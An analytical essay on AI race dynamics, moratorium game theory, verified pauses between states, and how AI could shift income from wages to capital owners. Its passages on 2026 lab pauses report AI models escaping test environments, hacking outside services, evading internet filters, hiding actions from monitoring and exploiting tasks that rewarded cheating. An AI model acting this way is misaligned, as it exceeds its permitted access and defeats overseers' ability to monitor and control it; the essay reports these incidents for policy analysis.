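People who think a moratorium is hopeless usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made a version of this case in 2025. According to Roussel and colleagues, he warned that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, citing Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. His example shows the danger of stopping alone, but it is little evidence about whether China would continue if both countries could stop together.

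Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side's best outcome is for both to hold back, and each races only because it fears the other will. They argue that the assumptions people use to justify racing are also reasons to avoid a race. If superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, a country about to lose the race might go to war to stop its rival. Technology that powerful would also be very dangerous if people lost control of it, and it could let a few people in the winning country take power there.

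Under Roussel and colleagues' payoffs, governments that fear a catastrophe more need much less confidence in each other to cooperate. When the countries are equal and *C* is 2, a government should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 79 percent likely to pause too. That threshold falls to 48 percent when *C* is 3 and to 20 percent when *C* is 5.

But both governments have to see the danger, and each has to know that the other does. A government that estimates *C* at less than 1.6 either faces a prisoner's dilemma or is happy to race. Pete Hegseth's statement that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment suggests that at least part of the American government thinks this way. If the Chinese government takes him at his word, it would have little reason to trust an American pause.

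### Deterrence by sabotage

Fear of an attack might restrain a government that neither trusts its rival nor worries about losing control of AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any major power would stop a rival from gaining decisive superiority through AI if it could. It could spy on the rival's project, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. A state that expected this response would not try to gain such superiority. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and maintained that it largely existed already. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how such threats might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

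A threat of sabotage can make a country pause even if the sabotage might fail. Suppose, in the example with equal countries, that one government thinks losing control is no worse than failing to win, so *C* is 0. Racing against a country that pauses is then worth 0.69 to it, and pausing is worth 0.5. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, a 28 percent chance of successful sabotage is enough to make it pause. This calculation ignores the damage a war would do to either side.

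The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has criticized the proposal because it depends on each state knowing how close the other is to superintelligence. Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot distinguish a dangerous training run from an expensive but harmless one, and a better algorithm leaves no trace. A state that guessed wrong could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If capability rises as steeply near the end as it does in Gan's scenario, the state might also have little time to decide.

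The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. To stop the leader's AI project, it would have to attack first, on uncertain intelligence, and might start a war with a nuclear power. If the leader doubts that its rival would take that risk, it may not be deterred. The leader could also spread its computers among many hidden or fortified sites, making both sabotage and inspection harder. These objections apply less to covert cyberattacks, which carry a lower risk of war, but such attacks may delay a project by only weeks.

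Sabotage is also hard to tell from an accident, because AI systems can now attack computers without anyone ordering them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If the models had hacked a Chinese data center during a crisis, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack.

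### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The Hugging Face attack also led to the clearest cases so far of frontier labs holding back voluntarily. OpenAI had already stopped staff from using one long-running model after the model failed in ways earlier tests had not caught, as it explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). After the attack, it halted some research in which its best models could run code or reach the internet. In August, it said its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out critically dangerous cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

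The longest pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Flawed tasks that rewarded cheating |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its next public models | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities |
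| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Claude's unauthorized access to outside systems |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent that got around internet restrictions |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. When OpenAI published the paper on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and product work continued.

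On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it too had paused some training and testing after Claude models gained access to real computer systems during evaluations. On August 14 it had said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging. For several weeks, then, both labs were holding back in part, but outsiders knew only about OpenAI's pause. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would find it hard to reward each other's restraint if they couldn't see it.

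The same post shows that the rivals did influence each other. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test. The disclosure gave Anthropic useful information about a shared danger, but it did not amount to an understanding that one company would slow down if the other did. The conditions that each company announced for resuming work concerned its own safeguards rather than its competitor's behavior.

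OpenAI's September pause was broader. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested its defenses, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The company decided never to resume training the model involved. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted the other work on October 1.

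During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting. In late October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not checked the repairs.

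None of this amounted to a general halt. Anthropic released its Fable 5.1 model at the start of September, when OpenAI was about to release Astra. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post, points out that Fable 5.1 had probably finished training well before its release, so the release does not show that Anthropic trained at full speed throughout the summer. But the speed-up METR found at Anthropic in October makes it unlikely that the pauses slowed the company much overall.

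The pauses also sacrificed little compared with the prize. If OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses had each stopped all its progress, the total delay would have been 25 days. Under Gan's assumptions about how much a head start matters, that delay would lower a lab's chance of winning against two equal rivals from 33.3 to 32.0 percent. A lab may accept that loss and still refuse to stop for a year.

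The companies also had enough reason to pause without fearing a shared catastrophe. A lab whose agents break into another company faces lawsuits and embarrassment, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. A developer without competitors would have had most of the same reasons to pause. The pauses are therefore good evidence that labs will stop to fix a failure they would be blamed for, but much weaker evidence that they will hold back against a danger that would mostly harm others.

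OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that it was urgent to advance safety work and prepare for similar models from other developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He evidently did not expect OpenAI's pause to stop its competitors. Anthropic distinguishes decisions a company can make alone from pacing across the whole field, which it says requires coordination between industry and government. It wants this coordination as soon as possible, but since February its policy has allowed it to continue development if it lacks a significant lead. A firm in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model would also want coordination, because it would gain if every firm paced itself but lose if it did so alone.

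## Agreements and rules that bind every competitor

A lab that slows down alone gives up most of its chance of winning and barely delays its rivals. Suppose one of three racing labs in Gan's model cuts its research share from 50 percent of its compute to 0.06 percent, the share all three would choose under a common rule. The other two would cut theirs only to 35 percent. By the arrival formula, they would finish the takeoff period in about 20 months instead of 18, and the slow lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent.

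| Limit on research share | Rivals' share if one lab obeys | Risk if one lab obeys | Risk if all three obey | Part of the common rule's gain that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The risk starts at 75 percent when all three labs race, so if one lab restrains itself, the risk falls by between a quarter and a third as much as it would if the same limit applied to all three. If the prize were worth less than three times each lab's existing business, the rivals would respond to one lab's small slowdown by going faster.

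A promise by all three labs would not hold in this model either. Once they had all slowed to 0.06 percent, each would gain by speeding up again, because a better chance at the prize is worth far more to it than the safety it would lose. Gan is more pessimistic here than Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model firms can respond to each other's moves and sometimes hold back without a rule. If Gan is right, a rule can change the pace only if it limits speed itself, covers every developer that could otherwise take the prize, and lets each of them check on the others.

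A rule that covered only American labs would have to be looser than 0.06 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a foreign follower that would catch a halted leader after 12 months. In that model, a leader that keeps at least 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research is never overtaken, and its takeoff period lasts about 47 months. But its lead shrinks to almost nothing by the end, and the follower creates danger of its own throughout. A monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raises worldwide risk in the model, because it slows the leader mainly near the end, when a follower that catches up would have very capable AI.

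### What the initiatives of 2026 limit

Four initiatives in the autumn of 2026 dealt with pace or safety at the frontier. None has yet put a limit on speed.

| Initiative | What it limits | Whom it binds | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing; it asks for tools | Nobody | Nothing |
| Amodei's three steps | Speed, if others agree to the second and third steps | Anthropic and OpenAI, on the first step only | Outside evaluators inside the labs |
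| White House Accord | Unsafe practices, but not speed | Six American companies, voluntarily | Outside auditors and board committees |
| United States-China dialogue | Military use of AI without human involvement | Two governments, by political promise | No published procedure |

More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow frontier AI. The request is modest but sensible, since governments are unlikely to accept a limit they cannot check.

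Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further, proposing that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate, the news agency ANI reported in September. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a lab could confirm that it was keeping to a limit, though their presence doesn't slow it down. Convincing competitors of this may be hard, because Anthropic's redactions to METR's report kept the key evidence from them.

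On September 29, President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for unauthorized access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees the results. The accord carries no penalties, but Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

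Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much compute to use for capability research and gains as much as before from speeding up. The audits might lead labs to devote more compute to safety, but in his model safer labs race faster, because each month of delay prevents less harm. If every lab raised the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 10 percent, capability research would rise from 50 to 59 percent of compute, and the risk would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. With a safety share of 25 percent, capability research would take the remaining 75 percent and the risk would be 54 percent. A common rule on capability research, with the same safety share, would reduce the risk to 4 percent.

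In the 25 percent case, the labs have no compute left for their customers. They accept this only because Gan's model omits the income they earn along the way, so real labs would probably offset less of the extra safety. Gan also does not measure how well the audits work, and the accord does not require companies to publish the results. An audit could slow a lab directly if it found a flaw that the lab had to fix before continuing, as OpenAI's tests of its own systems did during its September pause. Still, Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both signed the accord after declining to support Amodei's call for a slowdown, so they presumably did not expect the accord to slow anyone much.

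The American and Chinese governments announced their dialogue on September 25, along with a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

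Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Rediff also cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi appealed more generally for AI to be kept under human control. The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

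The promise on military decisions limits how armies use AI but not how fast labs develop it. The incident channel could still prevent a disaster, since a quick warning might keep one government from mistaking an accidental break-in by the other's AI for an attack.

The chip dispute is getting worse. The American rule on supplying chips to foreign data centers took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new curbs will test relations. The trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, which says the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

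### Checking a pause between two states

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much stricter agreement, which Gan describes. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers could train models only in audited clusters.

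Gan's model gives some idea of what a joint pause might achieve. If both countries race, the worldwide risk of catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month joint pause lowers it to 27 percent, hardly better than the 29 percent from a pause by the leader alone, but a joint pause can last longer. After 24 months the risk falls to 7 percent, but only if the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other country's AI, for instance by defending everyone against it. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower also finishes that period, the risk is still 79 percent.

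Chip counts are the most obvious check, because few factories make advanced chips and sales leave records. But they would miss chips that have already disappeared from those records. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. If the government secretly gathered them all and used them only for research, this hidden program would have two thirds as much research compute as a national program that spent half of China's compute on research. In Gan's model, progress rises with the square root of research compute, so the hidden program's own research would run at about 82 percent of the national program's speed. However, the chips would be hard to gather quietly because many private buyers hold them.

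Inspectors could confirm that a data center has the declared number of chips. They would find it harder to tell what the chips were being used for, because the same chips can be used to serve customers, study safety or train a stronger model. A pause that allows safety research would make this harder still, since some work, such as OpenAI's method for making models follow instructions, improves both safety and capability. Inspections would also miss undeclared sites.

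An agreement could require developers to report every training run above a certain size, but a developer could evade it by splitting the work into smaller runs. A rule that counted only the first phase of training would miss the later phases, which produced nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Small experiments that lead to better algorithms would fall below any practical threshold.

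All these checks also create a security risk. An inspector who learns where a country keeps its best chips and how it protects them also learns how to sabotage them. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare for this reason, but his model includes only the financial cost of monitoring. Inspections would reveal less new information if each side already spied heavily on the other.

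### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Monitoring does not have to catch every cheat to deter cheating. In an example with invented payoffs, Gan gives each country 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, but only 1.0 if the rival finds out and starts racing again. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay as long as

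1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *p* must be at least 32 percent. The threat to resume racing is believable, because a country that kept waiting while its rival advanced would get only 0.6.

"In time" means before the cheating country catches up with the frozen frontier. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later moves faster. Monitoring then has to detect it sooner, which costs more.

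| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Slowest average detection time that deters cheating | Value of the agreement to each country, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

The average detection time can be longer than the catch-up time because a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough. Once the agreement is worth less to each country than racing, which is worth 1.0, neither would keep it. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the limit is 25.5 months. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, which is longer than any of these limits.

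The agreement is also harder to maintain when rivals have similar amounts of compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from breaking the agreement would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country in the example would pay for. Chip controls therefore make an agreement easier to enforce by keeping China's compute low, though they may also make China less willing to sign one.

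Gan's dates depend on what counts as a successful breakout. He assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In his scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes that frontier, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff period first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. Gan also assumes that a country has a fixed 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If that time shrinks too, the agreement may fail earlier.

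An agreement that limited new data centers as well as research would slow the growth of compute and so last longer, but it could do less about better algorithms. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 50,000 chips to train at the start of a pause would need only about 5,600 two years later. A cluster of that size is much easier to hide, and the reporting threshold would have to fall to a ninth of its original level to catch it. A long agreement would therefore need regular revision, and each revision would give a dissatisfied government a chance to leave.

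Opponents of pacing object that it rewards whoever cheats. The 32 percent threshold only partly addresses this objection, because it makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that would tolerate only a 10 percent chance of successful cheating would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is over three times the most that either country would pay for. The payoffs are invented, though, and governments that feared a catastrophe more would pay for much more monitoring.

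### Antitrust law and incumbents

A limit that American labs negotiated among themselves could be illegal. An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly resembles an agreement to restrict output, which antitrust law normally forbids. The law firm Crowell & Moring, whose advice Gan cites, warned that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

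American law is more lenient toward joint research and standard-setting. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the authorities weigh the benefits of qualifying projects against the harm to competition. Gan suggests separating safety standards and limits on research from agreements on prices or output. A limit on research would free compute for serving customers, so existing models might become cheaper or faster while better ones arrived later. His model does not include prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain overall. Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law do not need a private agreement.

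Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect leading companies and their profits. A law would not resolve that concern. If every lab had to keep to the same share of chips for research, a newcomer with fewer chips could not catch up by using a larger share. The leaders would stay ahead and could sell their current models for longer. The critics' suspicion is understandable because the heads of several leading labs support pacing.

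Rules that slow AI development can still let competitors catch up with the leader. A law could limit research only at the frontier, so that newcomers could reach it but not push past it. This would resemble Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which only the leader waits. In Gan's model, three labs under a common rule develop AI as slowly as a single lab would, so a country could have a monopolist's caution and still have three companies competing for customers. But the leaders would earn more from their existing models while nobody could release a better one.

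## Who receives the income when machines do most of the work

The leading labs' profits matter more to everyone else when a larger share of a country's income goes to the owners of AI. Most people now live mainly on wages. If machines did most of the work, most income would go to the machines' owners, and for many countries those owners would live abroad.

### From wages to chips

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy that produces everything from physical capital and thinking. Physical capital includes buildings, ordinary machines, chips and robots. Every machine needs instructions, which can come from people or from AI, so machines and thinking are worth little without each other. If each input earns roughly what it contributes, the income from thinking divides as follows:

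labor's income / AI's income = β/(1 − β) × (*H*/*AI*)^ω

Here *H* is the amount of human thinking, *AI* is the amount of machine thinking and β is the weight of the human part. The exponent ω measures how well AI can replace people. If ω is below zero, AI still needs people, but if it is between zero and 1, AI can do all the essential work alone.

Suppose β is one half and AI grows to 100 times the amount of human thinking. Labor then receives 99 percent of the income from thinking if ω is −1, because people have become the scarce input, but only 9 percent if ω is 0.5.

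As long as AI remains a tool, ω is below zero. AI's share of income rises at first, then falls back toward zero as AI becomes plentiful, leaving the income to labor and physical capital.

If AI can fully automate some essential tasks but not others, workers move to the tasks that still require people. The automated products become cheap, and people spend more of their money on what only humans can provide. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it helps explain why haircuts get more expensive although barbers work no faster. Output rises much more than it would if AI were only a tool, and inequality may stay high for longer, but the final shares of income are the same in both cases.

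Once AI can do every essential task, labor's share of income falls toward zero. The share going to developers of AI models may rise sharply for a while. But a model can run on any suitable hardware, so machine thinking soon becomes more plentiful than the chips and robots needed to use it. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect the owners of hardware to end up with almost all the income. Suppose hardware earns 40 percent of income and thinking 60 percent, and the exponent that plays the same role for these two as ω is −1. If thinking then grows tenfold relative to hardware, hardware's share rises to 87 percent.

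This last step is less certain than the fall in labor's share. It holds only if thinking keeps growing faster than hardware, but the paper also assumes that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. With equal growth, hardware's share would stay constant under the formula and the companies that own the models would keep part of the income, though labor's share would still fall.

### Who owns the machines

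Everyone has one brain, so when people do the thinking, the income from it is spread fairly widely. Ownership is much less equal. Growiec and colleagues compare the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for stock in public companies.

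According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no stock in 2022. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in real estate, mostly homes, which are of no use in making chips or robots. If machines do most of the work, income inequality could therefore rise beyond the present inequality of wealth. The highest recorded national Gini coefficient for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

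Platypus Economics' *The Great Shift From Workers to Owners* cites US Treasury estimates that the top 1 percent of families receive about a tenth of labor income and more than half of capital income. Workers now receive about 64 percent of business income, net of the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. If workers' share fell to 20 percent and ownership stayed the same, the top 1 percent's share of this net income would rise from about 24 to 42 percent.

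Growiec and colleagues assume that the distribution of ownership stays the same, but Trammell and Patel expect it to become more unequal, because the rich save more and can buy into companies that are closed to small investors. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public as planned, more people will own part of them, but early investors will already have taken much of the gain.

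### When the owners live abroad

If a country rents its AI from foreign companies, its output could grow much more than its people's income. In an invented example, output triples from 100 to 300, labor's share falls from 60 to 20 percent, and the foreign-owned part of the remaining income rises from 20 to 60 percent. The income going to the country's own people then rises from 92 to 156, or about 70 percent.

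| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Income of domestic owners | 32 | 96 |
| Income of foreign owners | 8 | 144 |
| Income kept at home (wages plus domestic owners) | 92 | 156 |

Of the extra 200, foreign owners receive 136, domestic owners 64 and workers nothing. The country is still better off than if it had refused the technology, with an income of 156 instead of 92. But if foreigners had kept only their original 20 percent of capital income, the country's income would have been 252.

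Foreign ownership also makes the country look more equal. In the example, wages are 38 percent of the income kept at home, but would have been only 24 percent if the foreign-owned part had stayed at 20 percent. Growiec and colleagues find the same effect in their equations and point out that it comes with a lower total income for the country. The equations would be the same if AI systems, instead of foreign owners, controlled part of the capital and kept the proceeds.

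Some of this loss might not appear in official statistics. If a foreign company owns a data center inside the country, its profits from the center count toward gross domestic product (GDP) even though they leave the country. If the AI runs abroad, the fees for using it count as imports, which GDP excludes. In the example, output means production before subtracting what the country pays for AI.

The price of AI determines how much a country gains from importing it. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model a monopolist that restricts the supply of AI to raise its price. Other businesses then adopt AI more slowly and total output falls, though workers who compete with AI lose less pay. Competition between labs has the opposite effects, giving customers more of the gain but replacing workers sooner. Countries without a frontier lab may therefore benefit from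 competition between the United States and China because it gives them a choice of suppliers, including cheap Chinese ones.

Cheap models help less if hardware becomes scarce. The United States receives most of the world's new compute, so American companies would collect much of the income from it. Chinese labs also earn far less from their models than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Neither comparison measures how much any importing country pays. Part of the American companies' profit will also go to foreign shareholders.

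Beyond the fees, poor countries could lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster, largely by importing equipment that made their plentiful labor more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that this stops working when machines no longer need workers. Countries' relative incomes per person would then roughly reflect how much capital each started with. Oil and sunshine may attract data centers, as in the Gulf states, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of those in developing countries.

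### How far labor's share could fall

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies to Trammell and Patel that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 percent. He finds it plausible that AI will make machines much better substitutes for workers, but argues that labor's share would disappear only if people had no advantage left in any task or capital kept accumulating forever. Capital accumulates only while it earns enough to reward savers and replace machines that wear out or become obsolete, and fast progress in AI makes machines obsolete sooner.

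A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the speed of obsolescence could affect labor's share of income. Suppose that however many machines a country has, another $100 of them always adds at least $20 a year to output, and that savers want a return of 4 percent. If machines lose 10 percent of their value each year, they need to earn only 14 percent, so investors keep adding machines without limit and labor's share tends to zero. If machines lose 30 percent a year, they need to earn 34 percent, so the stock of machines eventually stops growing. Suppose also that when wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 20 percent more machines per worker. Capital's share then settles at 20/34, or 59 percent. Most of that would go to replacing obsolete machines, and workers would receive about 86 percent of the income left after replacement.

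Albrecht accepts that robots able to build other robots cheaply would make unlimited accumulation more likely. Growiec and colleagues assume that AI keeps growing faster than human work, so their argument does not require people to be useless at every task. They and Albrecht therefore disagree largely about whether something else, such as land, energy or obsolescence, eventually stops that growth.

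New kinds of work could also keep wages up. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that labor's share falls to about 40 percent if automation creates no new tasks for people, and recovers to about 60 percent if new tasks fully offset the automated ones. Economists disagree mainly about how many new tasks AI will leave for people, which the simulation doesn't establish. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to displace workers far more slowly than many AI executives do, and perhaps never to displace most of them.

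Weinzierl adds that a smaller share of income need not mean lower pay. In the calibrated model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10 percent more AI capital raises output by 1.38 percent and wages by 0.35 percent, so labor's share falls by about 1 percent. The model assumes AI and labor are fairly easy to substitute for each other. If they were hard to substitute, labor's share would rise instead.

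The average also hides differences between workers. In Jackson and Kanik's model, pay falls for people whose tasks AI can do, such as translators and customer service staff. Pay for people such as doctors and teachers rises in line with GDP, and pay for engineers who build AI rises faster. The model assumes that AI will always need humans to build it, which seems less likely to hold now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

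Jobs may also survive for a long time and then disappear quickly. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that a machine can take over a job only when it can do all the job's core tasks. If AI can do 90 percent of tasks, chosen at random, it has only a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of being able to replace a worker with ten core tasks. If it can do 99 percent, the chance rises to 90 percent. People who still have jobs may be well paid even as total labor income collapses, so high wages would be weak evidence that workers as a group were safe.

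### Wages and profits in 2026

Labor's share of American income had already fallen to 53.0 percent by the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines this share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. For decades before 2000, the share stayed between about 62 and 65 percent.

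A broader measure from the Commerce Department shows the same pattern. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, from a peak of about 58 percent in 1970. Domestic corporate profits reached a record 13.2 percent, compared with an average of 9 percent in the year before the pandemic. Average hourly pay still rose 1.0 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, but output per hour rose 2.1 percent.

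Platypus Economics cites research by Matt Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the long decline in workers' share of income to business owners reporting their earnings as profits instead of wages, often to save tax. The 64 percent that workers get after replacement costs is much higher than the official figure, but it too is low by historical standards.

AI cannot have caused most of the decline, which began long before anyone used language models at work. Economists also blame imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very large companies that need few workers. Alphabet made about six times as much profit as Walmart in 2025 with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

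The recent fall in labor's share of income is more suggestive of an effect from AI. econjared points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that labor's share used to rise when unemployment was low, because workers could bargain for more, but it has lately fallen despite low unemployment. Spending on AI has raised the profits of technology companies, which now earn about 30 percent of all profits in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, up from less than 20 percent before the pandemic. That shifts income toward owners even if AI has not yet replaced any workers. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, thinks AI may also be lowering labor's share directly, because it can do some of the tasks of highly paid workers. A computer science graduate, for example, might still find a job but earn less than expected.

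## Taxes and public funds that would spread the gains

Taxes on wages bring in less as machines take over work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out what could replace them. A 60 percent tax on wages yields 36 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, but only 6 percent when labor's share is 10 percent. Higher rates can't close the gap. In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

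*s* / (1 + ε*s*)

where *s* is labor's share and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay makes people work about 5 percent less. The maximum is then 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, and 9.5 percent when it is 10 percent. American taxes of all kinds now come to about 25 percent of output, and Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026) puts labor's part of federal revenue at about three quarters.

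Output would probably grow too. If it grew sixfold, 6 percent of it would be as much money as 36 percent was before, so the government could still pay for today's schools and pensions. But the gap between people who own machines and people who don't would be much wider, and a tax on wages could do little to narrow it.

### Normal returns and rents

Most of the income that replaces wages would go to owners of capital, so it matters which part of that income a government taxes. The normal return is the minimum that would make someone undertake an investment, given its risk, and anything above that is rent. Suppose investors will build a data center only if they expect to earn 8 percent a year. If it would earn exactly 8 percent and the government takes a quarter of that, they expect 6 percent and don't build. If it would earn 20 percent, the government could take most of the extra 12 percentage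 points and they would still build.

Under standard tax theory, governments should therefore tax rents heavily and leave normal returns untaxed. But the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose ten companies each invest 10 in a risky kind of AI, nine fail, and the tenth ends up worth 150. The winner seems to have made a rent of 140, but the ten together only turned 100 into 150. A 50 percent tax on the winner's gain would leave the investors with 80, less than they put in, and anyone who expected such a tax would not have invested.

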